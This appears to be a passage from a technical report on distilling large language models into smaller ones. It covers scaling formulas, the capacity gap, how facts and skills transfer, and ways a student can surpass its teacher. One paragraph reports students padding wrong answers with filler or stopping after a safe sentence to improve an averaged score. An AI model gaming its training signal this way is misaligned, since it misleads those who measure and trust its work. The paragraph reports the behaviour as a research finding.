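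One possible explanation is that a student trained on full traces learns to reason at length, which helps only if it can run long enough to finish. A student trained on summaries may learn a shorter route to the answer, and RL then teaches it much of what the summaries left out. If that is right, traces are most useful to a developer that wants the best possible result on each task, and least useful to one that wants to run as many cheap copies as its chips allow. However, the study covered only programming and cybersecurity, and long reasoning may help more on a research task that takes days than on a benchmark.

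OpenAI concluded that protecting reasoning traces can limit the transfer of dangerous cybersecurity skills. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and its results only partly support it. The results also do not show how much distillation as a whole contributes, because both students learned from a teacher. To measure that, OpenAI would have needed a third student that went straight from pretraining to RL.

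Liu and colleagues made this comparison in mathematics, and their teacher added only about two points to the score from RL alone. In the Qwen3 team's tests, however, on-policy distillation beat RL while using a tenth of the processor time. The two results are compatible if a teacher mostly saves computing power and does less to raise the level a student can eventually reach with enough RL. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips, that saving could still be most of the benefit.

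## What a smaller model can and cannot hold

A good teacher can greatly reduce the training a student needs, but it cannot add parameters to the student. Each parameter is stored in a fixed number of bits, so a smaller network can store less information however long it trains. A smaller network also does less computation per token, although it can partly compensate by writing out its reasoning.

A student model's storage limit matters only if what it has to learn doesn't fit. Large models may waste much of their storage, and some abilities need far less than others. Skills such as working through a calculation seem to compress well, while facts that can't be derived from other facts hardly compress at all.

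### A formula for the student's loss

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured how a student's performance depends on its size, the amount of text it trains on and the quality of its teacher. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to 697 distillation runs. Their students started from scratch and learned to match the teacher's full next-token probabilities on ordinary web text. Distillation therefore replaced pretraining, whereas most of the methods described earlier refine a student that is already pretrained.

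They judged each model by its loss on text it had not seen. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8%, and a loss of 2.0 to about 14%. For a model that trains without a teacher, the fitted formula is

L = 1.22 + (3355/N^0.408 + 18186/D^0.431)^0.452

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.22 is the loss that remains for any model, because text is partly unpredictable. More text shrinks the second fraction towards zero but doesn't change the first, so each size of model has a minimum loss. For a model with 546 million parameters, that minimum is 2.18.

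The formula for a distilled student is

S = T + g × (2243/N^0.321 + 24181/D^0.637)^0.764

g = T^−2.549 × (1 + (T/(1.315 × L))^11.1)^−47

S is the student's loss, T is the teacher's, and L is the loss the same student would have reached on the same text without a teacher. The teacher's size and training data do not appear because they affect the student only through T. The large bracket in the first line measures how hard it is for a student of this size to imitate anything, and g adjusts that for the particular teacher. If the teacher is about as good as the student would be alone, g is small and the student copies it almost exactly. If the teacher is much better, g is larger and the student falls well short of it.

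Suppose a student with 546 million parameters trains on 10.9 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Its teacher has 7.75 billion parameters, was also trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and has a loss of 2.00. Without the teacher, the student's two fractions are 0.91 and 0.86. Their sum raised to the power 0.452 is 1.29, and the loss is 2.51. With the teacher, the bracket is 2.62 and g is 0.142, so the loss is 2.00 + 0.142 × 2.62, or 2.38. Distillation therefore closes a little over a quarter of the gap between the student's loss and the teacher's. To reach 2.38 with ordinary pretraining, the student would need about 45 billion tokens, roughly four times as many.

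### When a teacher is worth having

The advantage shrinks as the student sees more text. With the same student and teacher, the two formulas give these losses:

| Tokens the student trains on | Ordinary pretraining | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 10.9 billion | 2.51 | 2.38 |
| 100 billion | 2.32 | 2.29 |
| 512 billion | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Unlimited | 2.18 | 2.19 |

A teacher therefore helps a student approach its floor sooner but does not lower it. Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary pretraining always catches up with distillation eventually, though later for larger students.

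The teacher also has to process every token the student learns from. In the example, it has 14 times as many parameters as the student, and its single pass over the text takes nearly five times as much computation as training the student does. Distillation therefore takes 5.7 times as much computation as training the student alone, while ordinary pretraining on four times as much text would match the result. A smaller teacher would help a little less but take far less computation to run. If the developer also has to train the teacher and will use it for only one student, ordinary pretraining is always the better choice. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or will serve several purposes, as is usually the case for a company with a frontier model.

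The first formula also gives a rough estimate of how small a model can be and still match the 7.75-billion-parameter teacher. A model with 3 billion parameters would need about 900 billion training tokens, six times as many as the teacher had. Training it would take 2.3 times as much computation as training the teacher, but generating each token would then take about 2.6 times less. With unlimited text, the smallest model that could reach the teacher's loss would have 1.6 billion parameters. That is nearly fivefold compression, but it is possible only because the teacher was trained on too little text to make full use of its size. With unlimited text, the teacher's own loss would fall to about 1.81, which the 1.6-billion-parameter model could not match.

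These figures measure how well a model predicts web text, which is very different from doing research. Most models in the study scored close to chance on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

### Why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student

In the formula, a better teacher lowers T but raises g, and beyond a certain point the second effect is larger. For the same 546-million-parameter student on 10.9 billion tokens, the student's loss follows a U-shaped curve:

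| Teacher's loss | Student's loss |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.53 |
| 2.2 | 2.41 |
| 2.0 | 2.38 |
| 1.8 | 2.35 |
| 1.6 | 2.38 |
| 1.4 | 2.51 |

The last teacher is by far the best in the table, but its student does no better than it would have alone. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues saw it in their own runs, and in every case the difference between the two models' probabilities grew with the teacher's ability. A better teacher makes finer distinctions, and a small student trained to copy them all has less capacity left for the ones it could have learned.

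A larger teacher can produce a worse student. In *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) pruned models from two older families, GPT-2 and Pythia, to several smaller sizes and distilled each original into its pruned copies. For a student of a given size, the best teacher was consistently about 2.5 times as large. The researchers then distilled the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA 2 into 3-billion-parameter students. The smaller teacher's student scored 28.5% on MMLU and 22.5% on DROP, a reading test. The larger teacher's student scored 26.8% and 18.9%, although the larger teacher was itself better on both tests.

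By the 2.5 rule, the student in the worked example should have a teacher with about 1.4 billion parameters. The formula gives a best teacher of roughly 60 billion, which is a hundred times the student's size and far larger than any teacher Busbridge's group tested. The MMLU scores are weak evidence for the smaller ratio, since random guessing scores 25%. Pruning may also account for some of the difference, because a student cut from a 13-billion-parameter model has lost over three-quarters of its teacher's network, while one cut from a 7-billion-parameter model has lost less than 60%.

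A teacher and student can be mismatched for reasons other than size. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained, with four different teachers: the standard Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and a version of each with extra RL in mathematics. The larger RL model was the strongest, averaging 65.4% over seven mathematics tests, but it was the least effective teacher in their training curves. The most effective was the smaller RL model, which averaged 50.2%.

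To explain this, they defined a measure called informativeness. For each response the student writes, they average over its n tokens the difference between the teacher's and the student's log-probabilities:

s = (1/n) × Σ (ln P(token) − ln Q(token))

Here P is the teacher's probability and Q the student's. Informativeness is the average of s over the student's correct responses minus its average over the wrong ones. If correct responses average −0.1 and wrong ones −0.3, informativeness is +0.2, and training moves the student towards its correct responses. If the averages are swapped, training moves it towards its wrong responses.

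With the larger RL model as teacher, informativeness stayed negative. With the smaller RL model, it started negative and rose above zero, and the student's scores then rose too. With the two standard models, it stayed around zero, and the student improved quickly before levelling off. So a strong teacher can evaluate a weak student's work poorly, perhaps because none of the student's attempts resemble what the teacher would write.

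The harm was smaller than this account implies. The article describes the strongest teacher's student as stuck near 2% on AIME 2025, but its table of final results lists 13.5%, against 13.7% for the best teacher's student. Across all seven tests, the two students averaged 28.1% and 28.6%.

Those averages come from runs in which the researchers capped extreme penalties. Without a cap, a student can improve the average in s by padding its response. A wrong response of 500 tokens with a total penalty of 100 averages −0.2 per token, but if the student adds 1,500 tokens of harmless filler, the average improves to −0.05 even though the answer is still wrong. Other students learned to write a safe opening sentence and stop. An alternative to the cap replaces each penalty x with ln(1 + x), which turns a penalty of 3.9 into 1.6. It worked better than the cap with the smaller RL model and worse with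 the larger one.

The ranking of the teachers reversed, though only slightly, when Wang and colleagues used the standard Qwen3-1.7B as the student. This model has as many parameters as the base model but has gone through post-training. It averaged 34.4% on four competition tests when taught by the larger, stronger RL model and 33.4% when taught by the smaller one. Since the two students are the same size, the reversal came from how closely the student's way of working resembled the teacher's. More training can repair that kind of mismatch, but not a shortage of parameters. Li, Zuo and colleagues also repaired such a mismatch when they fixed failing runs by first training the student on the teacher's texts.

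### Skills pass on more easily than facts

A score on a mathematics test combines knowledge with the ability to use it. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) separates the two with an artificial task. Each fact is a table that assigns a random digit to each of 100 pairs of digits, so a model can answer questions about a table only if it has memorised it. A skill is the ability to carry out a seven-step calculation with these tables in the right order. The calculation can be a chain, in which each step uses the result of the previous step, or a tree, in which the model works out separate branches and then combines them, so it has to go back for a result it produced several steps earlier.

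The starting student had learned 20 tables and how to follow chains, but it almost never solved trees and had never seen five other tables. Tang and Yang trained one copy of this student on the five new tables to make a fact teacher, and another on trees that used only the old tables to make a skill teacher. They used an unchanged copy as a control teacher, to check that distillation alone did not produce the gains. They ran the experiment on four base models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, using on-policy distillation with reverse KL.

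Students of the skill teacher solved 79.1% of trees with shapes that neither they nor their teacher had seen in training, compared with 0.7% for students of the unchanged copy. Students of the fact teacher correctly answered only 13.1% of single questions about the new tables and 0.5% of the seven-step chains that relied only on those tables. The fact teacher itself answered all the single questions correctly. It was the same size as its students, so they had enough parameters to store the tables, but the training method failed to teach them the facts.

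The cause was mostly the direction of the KL divergence. Suppose the teacher gives the right digit a probability of 0.99 and a particular wrong digit 0.001, while the student gives them 0.001 and 0.999. Forward KL pushes up the student's logit for the right digit with a strength of 0.99. Reverse KL multiplies the push by the student's own tiny probability for that digit, which makes it about 0.014, or some 70 times weaker. When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, correct answers to single questions rose from 11% to 54% for Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% for Google's Gemma-2-2B. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text made little difference to facts, but skills generally improved more when the student wrote it.

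They then tried real questions. A teacher that had learned the answers to 809 questions about events of 2026 scored 84.6% on them, but its student fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. A teacher trained on competition mathematics scored 43.8% on 201 new problems, and its student rose from 17.4% to 23.9%. The mathematics result is less impressive than it looks, because the fact teacher's student also rose to 19.4% on those problems, even though that teacher was worse at mathematics than the starting student. The two students differ by only about nine problems out of 201.

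Still, the artificial experiment is well controlled, and the facts in the real questions did not transfer at all. DeepSeek-V4, for example, learned from more than ten expert teachers by on-policy distillation with reverse KL. This evidence suggests that it picked up the experts' ways of working much better than their knowledge. A student trained this way needs to get its facts from pretraining or from another training stage with forward KL.

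### How many facts fit in a parameter

A small model's size limits how many facts it can store, and researchers can measure that limit. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. Because they drew these details at random, they could calculate how many bits of information the data contained. With enough training, models stored about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of sizes and designs.

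Each of these invented lives takes roughly 47 bits, including 16 for the birth date, plus about 5 more to record that the person exists. A model with 100 million parameters can store 200 million bits, or nearly four million people, if it sees each fact about 1,000 times. With 100 exposures, capacity falls from 2 bits per parameter to 1, so rare facts take up twice the space. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter from a different method, so the exact capacity is uncertain.

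Storing weights in 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but storing them in 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter, so a 4-bit model holds fewer facts per gigabyte than an 8-bit one. A mixture-of-experts model that used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token lost just a factor of 1.3 in capacity. Storing facts therefore takes memory, but using them takes little arithmetic, and many copies of a model running on the same chips can share one set of weights.

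Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than English Wikipedia and all English-language textbooks. Real models of that size store far less, partly because most of their training text is of little use. In one experiment where each useful fact appeared 100 times in training, making seven-eighths of the training tokens junk reduced the model's capacity for those facts 20-fold. Adding a marker to the useful text, similar to the name of its source website, reduced the loss to a factor of two.

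Tests of existing models also show that larger models know more facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) asked models 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, such as the founding year of a little-known museum or the speciality of a minor computer scientist. Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, which accounted for 91% of the variation. Storage grows in proportion to size, but scores grow only with its logarithm because a few facts are very common and most are rare. Each further point requires the model to learn many more rare facts.

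Li found that models of a fixed size gained only 0.13 percentage points a month on his test of factual knowledge, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On ordinary benchmarks, the number of parameters needed for a given score has been halving about every three and a half months. If factual knowledge compressed at the same rate, the gain would have been 1.3 points a month. That predicted rate also implies that each doubling of size is worth about 4.5 points, so a student a fifth the size of its teacher would score about ten points lower, regardless of when it was released.

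Li's study, a single-author paper from the company Pine AI, dropped questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one did not, which makes the link between size and score look tighter than it is. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found a looser link in a separate test, where size accounted for 79% of the variation among 16 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters. Both studies also found that the relevant size of a mixture-of-experts model is its total number of parameters, not the number it uses for each token.

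*Predictable Confabulations* found that Meta's Llama models held more factual knowledge than others of their size, while Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models held less. Both Google and Alibaba have used distillation to train small models. A loss of facts during distillation would fit what Tang and Yang observed, but differences in pretraining data could produce the same pattern.

### Looking facts up

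A model with search tools does not have to remember everything. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the number of facts a model can memorise grows in proportion to its size, and concluded that models of ordinary size cannot hold all public facts and need to retrieve some. Li cites an estimate that memorising the whole of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters. He also cites work in which models answered questions about obscure subjects unreliably from memory but did better with retrieved text.

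Retrieval, however, adds tokens that must be paid for at every use. Suppose a small model costs a fifth as much per token as a large one, and reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, as in OpenAI's prices for GPT-6.1 Sol. The large model answers a question from memory in 1,000 tokens. The small model reads 2,000 tokens of documents, then writes an answer of the same length. This costs 28% as much as using the large model, compared with 20% without the reading. If the question takes ten such lookups, the two models cost the same. Storing a fact in the weights is another case of amortisation, so it makes sense for facts that come up constantly, while retrieval makes sense for the rest.

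The small model must also know that there is something to look up. An AI system debugging a training run can search for the error message. Searching for a method from another field is harder when nothing in the problem mentions it.

### A model that does only AI research

A specialist model could leave out most of what a general model stores. If the useful literature of AI research amounts to 200,000 papers of 8,000 words each, it contains 1.6 billion words, about 8% of the text in Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks. If it is no denser in facts than that text, it holds about a billion bits of knowledge. Storing them would take half a billion parameters at 2 bits each, or a billion if the model saw each fact only 100 times. A model with 4 billion parameters, which fits easily on one graphics card, has at least four times that number. An automated researcher therefore probably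 doesn't need to be large just to store knowledge of its field.

The rest of the model is harder to estimate. Bojie Li divides a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that carry out procedures such as reasoning and tool use, and those that handle language. Better training methods shrink the procedural and language groups, while specialisation mainly shrinks the factual group. If facts took up 60% of a large model and a specialist model needed a tenth of them, the specialist could be a little under half the size. If facts took up 20%, it could be only 18% smaller. Nobody can yet measure these shares reliably in a real model.

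Choosing the training text carefully should help a specialist model more than this arithmetic suggests. In the experiment with junk data, useless text wasted training time and also reduced how many useful facts the model retained. A developer who trains a small model mostly on code, papers and experimental records would avoid some of that loss.

Distillation already saves more compute on narrow abilities. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 into the Qwen2.5 models saved far more pretraining compute on competition mathematics than on graduate science questions, which need more knowledge. None of these studies tested a model built only for AI research. The savings for such a model are hard to judge from these results because research needs both narrow skill and knowledge whose relevance is hard to foresee. For example, on-policy distillation adapts a 2011 method for training programs to imitate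 an expert. A specialist trained on every language model paper but not on imitation learning might not find that method.

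## Whether a student can surpass its teacher

Several experiments from 2026 report small students that beat larger teachers, nearly always with help from something besides imitation, such as a check on whether the answer was right. Imitation itself aims only to match the teacher. Most of the wins are limited to a few points on mathematics tests or a wider margin in a simulated environment. If training could never lift a student above its teacher, a small specialist might fall short even with enough capacity for its job. Each round of compression would also lose some ability, so developers could not use distillation to build a series of better models.

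### Why imitation has a ceiling

Both directions of KL divergence are zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, and positive otherwise. The student with the lowest possible loss is therefore an exact copy, mistakes included. Suppose the teacher solves a problem in 60% of its attempts, and count only right and wrong answers. A student that solves the problem 90% of the time has a reverse KL of

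0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23

If a teacher solves a problem 60% of the time, a student that solves it only 40% of the time has a reverse KL of 0.08. A student that solves it more often than the teacher can have a higher loss, and more training on that loss would pull its success rate down to 60%.

Something like this happened when Li and colleagues trained an RL-improved model towards its own earlier version and the gains from RL disappeared. The formula that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to pretraining has the same limit built in, because it always gives the student a higher loss than its teacher. *SERA* (2026), which describes a cheap way to train agents that repair software, concludes that a student's performance is largely limited by its teacher's.

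However, the limit applies only to a student that has reached the lowest possible loss, and a student partway through training can be better at a task than its teacher. The loss also covers every token, including wording that doesn't affect the answer. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a 1.7-billion-parameter student write 8,192 solutions to mathematical problems and compared the student's token probabilities with those of a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The average gap was 3.5 times as large at style tokens, such as formatting and linking phrases, as at mathematical tokens, such as numbers and operators. A student can therefore lower its loss a good deal by adopting the teacher's phrasing, without solving any more problems.

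### Ways past the ceiling

A student can surpass its teacher by averaging out the teacher's random errors, by training only on checked answers, by learning from several teachers, or by training on a reward that does not come from the teacher.

A teacher's random errors partly cancel over many examples because they differ from one response to the next, but its consistent mistakes don't. Suppose the teacher answers a question correctly 70% of the time and scatters the other 30% over many different wrong answers. A student that matches these probabilities exactly is also right 70% of the time if the software picks answers at random according to them. But if the software always picks the most probable answer, the student is right every time. The teacher could gain as much from the same rule, or from a majority vote among its own attempts, so the student mainly learns to do what the teacher can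 already do, with less computation.

Before 2026, the best-known students that beat their teachers had at least as many parameters as those teachers, so their results are no evidence that a smaller model can do the same. In 2018 Furlanello and colleagues trained "born-again networks", students of the same design and size as their teachers, and the students did better. In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a large model learns from a smaller model's labels. The large models did better than the small ones, though not as well as they did with correct labels. The likely reason is that the large model already has the ability from pretraining and needs the labels only to learn which task to perform. If a small model sorts reviews into positive and negative with 80% accuracy and its mistakes are scattered, a large model that already understands reviews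 may learn to judge whether a review is positive, because that is simpler than reproducing the mistakes.

More recent work suggests that on-policy distillation can improve a student even when the teacher's answers are wrong. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) compares a teacher with extra post-training to one trained by the same recipe as the student. The post-trained teacher improved the student even on a set of problems that this teacher never solved, while the other teacher did not help even when it solved every problem. The researchers attribute the gains to the pattern of the teacher's confidence, meaning where in a response it is nearly certain of the next token and where it is not.

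Checking the teacher's answers removes its failures from the training data. *ChartVerse* (2026), a method for training models to answer questions about charts, used questions with verifiable answers and filtered the examples. Its student surpassed its teacher, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. A better teacher still helped more than additional data. An 8-billion-parameter student trained on 100,000 examples from a 235-billion-parameter model was better than one trained on 600,000 from the smaller teacher.

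Students trained on filtered outputs often fail to surpass their teachers. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, a student trained only on verified solutions still scored below its teacher. *WebSTAR* (2025) trains models that operate websites, using OpenAI's computer-use model as the teacher. It removed individual bad steps, which worked better than judging each attempt as a whole, and its 32-billion-parameter student came much closer to the teacher without passing it. On tasks that involved the Hugging Face website, the student reached the 100-step limit in 65% of cases, compared with 28% for the teacher. Filtering can't supply successful examples of tasks the teacher always fails.

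A student distilled from several teachers can have a broader set of skills than any of them. In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied RL to two copies of Qwen3-4B, one in mathematics and one in programming, and distilled both into the original model. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the student averaged 46.4% on mathematics tests, against the mathematics teacher's 46.0%, and 60.6% on programming tests, against the programming teacher's 61.2%. The student roughly matched each teacher in that teacher's own subject, so it was a better generalist than either, though all three models were the same size.

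In principle, a student can surpass its teacher if its reward does not depend on the teacher. If a program can test the answer, training can reinforce a correct solution even when the teacher would have assigned it a low probability. But RL alone can only reinforce solutions the student sometimes finds by itself.

### What small students reach by imitation alone

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) measures how far ordinary on-policy distillation takes students of different sizes. The researchers distilled Qwen3-8B into versions with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters on about 13,600 mathematical problems, with no reward for correct answers. They tested each student on problems from two competitions and on school mathematics, with 32 to 48 attempts per problem. They recorded the share of single attempts that succeeded and the share of problems the student solved at least once, which shows what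 it can reach with many tries. For example, a student with a 5% chance of solving a problem per attempt has a 91% chance of solving it at least once in 48 attempts.

The averages over the three tests, in per cent, were as follows.

| Student | One attempt, before | At least one success in many attempts, before | One attempt, after | Teacher, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, no reasoning trace | 42.7 | 73.6 | 54.9 | 59.5 |
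| 1.7 billion, no reasoning trace | 29.4 | 64.6 | 44.0 | 59.5 |
| 0.6 billion, no reasoning trace | 4.8 | 51.2 | 32.8 | 59.5 |
| 4 billion, with reasoning trace | 53.2 | 76.8 | 65.1 | 85.7 |
| 1.7 billion, with reasoning trace | 35.8 | 66.4 | 39.2 | 85.7 |
| 0.6 billion, with reasoning trace | 23.8 | 59.1 | 29.4 | 85.7 |

In all 27 combinations of student size, test and training set-up, students solved a smaller share of problems in a single attempt after distillation than they had in many attempts before it. Distillation made them more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. Problems that a student had never solved beforehand contributed at most an eighth of the gain. The main exception was the 4-billion-parameter student with a reasoning trace on the hardest test, where the share of problems it could solve in 48 attempts rose from 40% to 70%.

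No student matched the teacher, and smaller students scored further below it. Without a reasoning trace, the largest, middle and smallest students reached 92%, 74% and 55% of the teacher's score. With a trace, they reached 76%, 46% and 34%.

A student's reach, meaning the share of problems it can solve given many attempts, can be above or below its teacher's score. Without a reasoning trace, the two larger students could already solve more problems in many attempts than the teacher solved in one, but imitation did not develop this potential to surpass it. With a reasoning trace, even the largest student's reach was below the teacher's score, so it could have surpassed the teacher only by solving problems it had failed to solve in dozens of attempts.

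Some of the small students' shortfall came from failing to finish their responses. Distillation taught them little about when to end a reasoning trace. The teacher usually would have stopped where a student did, but when a student kept writing, the teacher typically gave stopping a probability of no more than one in ten million at any point, so nothing in the training encouraged the student to stop. After distillation, the smallest student hit the length limit in 63% of its attempts, up from 39% before. The correct value appeared somewhere in 24% of those unfinished responses, compared with about 4% expected by chance. Running to the limit also uses far more computing power than stopping at the answer.

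### Continuing in the teacher's direction

Yang and colleagues found a way to make the target better than the teacher. It uses a third model, the reference, which in the simplest case is the student before distillation. If the teacher is an RL-trained version of the reference, the difference between the two shows what RL changed. Training can then aim for a point further along in the same direction. For a whole response y, the target is

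ln Q(y) = ln P(y) + (λ − 1) × (ln P(y) − ln R(y))

P(y) and R(y) are the probabilities that the teacher and the reference write the response. Q(y) is the student's probability, before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. At λ = 1 the second term vanishes and the student copies the teacher. Between 0 and 1 the student aims for a point between the reference and the teacher. Above 1 it goes beyond the teacher, which Yang and colleagues call reward extrapolation.

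Suppose the reference gives a correct solution a probability of 50%, the teacher gives it 70%, and the only alternative is a wrong solution. With λ at 1.25, the target for the correct solution is 74%. But extrapolation also magnifies mistakes. If RL had instead lowered the teacher's probability to 40%, the target would be 38%.

In the main test, the student was Qwen3-4B and the teacher was a copy of it trained with RL on mathematics. Before distillation, the student averaged 15.4% on four competition tests and the teacher 46.0%. Ordinary on-policy distillation raised the student to 46.5%, and extrapolation with λ = 1.25 raised it to 48.0% in 50 training steps. Another 100 steps of RL raised the teacher only to 46.9%, so the student did not score higher simply because the teacher's training had stopped early. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable, probably because the student learned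 to favor tokens to which the teacher gave unusually high probabilities for reasons unrelated to correctness.

With extrapolation, the student with two teachers also beat both, scoring 47.7% in mathematics and 62.0% in programming. Small students still did not beat a large teacher. The teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored 59.7%, while extrapolation raised the 4-billion-parameter student's score from 42.6% with ordinary distillation to 45.3%, and the 1.7-billion-parameter student's from 23.1% to 25.4%.

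A small student's starting version is a poor reference for a large teacher, because the two differ in size and writing habits as well as in what the teacher learned through RL. Using the teacher's version from before RL as the reference improved the results, but a developer needs to have that version and run it during training. Tests by other groups support this explanation. When Fang and colleagues extrapolated from Qwen teachers, their 1.7-billion-parameter student gained two to four points over ordinary distillation, but with a 7-billion-parameter teacher from Xiaomi's MiMo family, the student lost about six.

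### Letting results decide when to follow the teacher

Moving a student slightly towards its teacher can make the student worse, even if the teacher is better overall. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) makes this argument about the usual losses, which shift probability towards the teacher's choices whether or not those choices help the current student. Suppose a student solves 60% of problems by a simple method, and the teacher solves 90% by a harder one. If the student succeeds only 20% of the time with the harder method, using it for half the problems lowers the student's overall success to 40%. A student with enough capacity may eventually master the harder method, but a small one may never do so.

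Training can use a check on the student's answers to select which of the teacher's preferences the student follows. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) build the teacher into the reward. The student writes a group of responses to a problem, and a program checks the answers. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight responses are right, the advantage is about 1.7 for each right response and −0.6 for each wrong one. Ordinary RL applies a response's advantage equally to all its tokens.

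The teacher's probabilities determine how credit is divided among the tokens of each correct response. The software divides the teacher's probability for each token by the student's, then rescales these ratios so that their geometric mean is one. If a short response has three tokens with ratios of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the weights become 2, 1 and 0.5, and training strengthens the tokens by about 3.5, 1.7 and 0.9. Tokens with higher ratios get more of the credit, but the total does not shrink merely because the teacher would have phrased the solution differently.

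The researchers apply these weights only to correct responses, because on wrong ones they would increase the penalty for tokens the teacher favored. In a test that also weighted wrong responses, the average score of the 4-billion-parameter student fell by 8.8 points.

The teacher was a version of Qwen3-8B with extra RL, and the tests were ten collections of mathematical problems.

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter student | Average score |
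|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 56.0% |
| Distillation and RL losses added together | 56.4% |
| RL without a teacher | 57.4% |
| Distilled RL | 59.0% |
| *Teacher* | *59.0%* |

The student scored higher than its teacher on five of ten tests, tied on one and scored lower on four. A model with half the parameters achieved the same result in mathematics. But RL without a teacher came within 1.6 points, so the teacher contributed little to the final performance, much as in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Smaller students scored far lower, at 46.5% with 1.7 billion parameters and 40.0% with 1.5 billion.

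*Dr. OPD* (2026) also uses the student's results to choose which of the teacher's signals to follow. Its 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 35.0% in mathematics, higher than its 4-billion-parameter teacher, while ordinary distillation left a substantial gap. This is one of the clearest cases of a student surpassing its teacher, although the researchers claim it only for the mathematics average.

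RL has nothing to strengthen if all of the student's attempts fail, but a stronger model can help the student succeed. In *MInTRL* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a student with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters writes a solution in pieces of 512 tokens, and a better-trained 4-billion-parameter model reviews each piece. If the reviewer finds a wrong step, the software deletes everything from that step on, the reviewer writes a correction of up to 64 tokens, and the student continues from there. The reviewer reads each response up to four times, so it adds at most 256 tokens. The reward depends only on a program's check of the final answer.

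A few corrections can matter a great deal. Suppose a solution depends on two steps, and the student takes each only 1% of the time. Even if it does everything else perfectly, it will find the solution about once in 10,000 attempts, which is too rare to learn from in practice. With a correction at each step, it finds the solution regularly and can learn from it. Too many corrections produce text so unlike the student's own that it learns little, and the gains were largest with a moderate number. The method beat the best competing one by up to 9.4 points.

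### Reinforcement learning after distillation

A developer that wants a student to surpass its teacher has reason to do RL last. Distillation after RL can erase RL's gains, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiment. In the runs by Wang, Li and colleagues, scores rose quickly with ordinary distillation and then levelled off, and using more student responses per problem hardly helped. RL raised scores more slowly but for longer. When they added the two losses together, scores declined late in training, perhaps because the pull towards the teacher worked against further gains from the reward. Chen and colleagues accordingly stop using their reviewer after an initial phase and finish with ordinary RL.

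OpenAI's comparison of students trained on exact reasoning traces with students trained on visible output fits this pattern, since later RL removed most of the difference between them. Distillation gives the student a good starting point at low cost, but RL determines more of its final performance. An early advantage can still help a developer who lacks the compute for a long RL run. It can also do harm if it comes from distillation with reverse KL, which can make the student's outputs less varied and leave RL fewer alternatives to reinforce.

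### Students that overtake their teacher and fall back

Ordinary distillation without any reward can also carry a small student past its teacher, at least for a while. In *Beyond the Teacher*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating an apple and putting it on a table. The student, a small Gemma model called E4B, succeeded at 16.5% of the tasks before training, and its 31-billion-parameter teacher succeeded at 68.9%. During on-policy distillation the student rose to 82.8%, then fell to 73.7% by the end. Nine of the eleven runs, which included several distillation methods, showed a similar rise and fall.

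The student overtakes its teacher because its own strengths take time to disappear. Training changes the student fastest where its probabilities differ most from the teacher's. Suppose a task requires two correct decisions. The teacher makes each one correctly 83% of the time, so it succeeds at 0.83 × 0.83, or 69%, of tasks. The student starts out getting one decision right 99% of the time and the other 10%, so it succeeds at 9.9% of tasks. The gap is 0.73 on the weak decision and 0.16 on the strong one, so the weak one improves faster than the strong one declines. In Zhong and colleagues' version of this model, which uses update speeds chosen for illustration, the student's success rate rises to 82% and then drops to the teacher's 69%, even though its loss falls throughout.

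The measurements support this account. At their peaks, the Gemma student and a 2-billion-parameter Qwen student solved 57% of the tasks their teachers usually failed and more than 93% of those their teachers usually solved. The Qwen student's average probability of taking actions that had led to success but that the teacher strongly disfavoured then fell from 0.36 to 0.12 within five updates. The later decline in performance was mostly on tasks the teacher solved unreliably.

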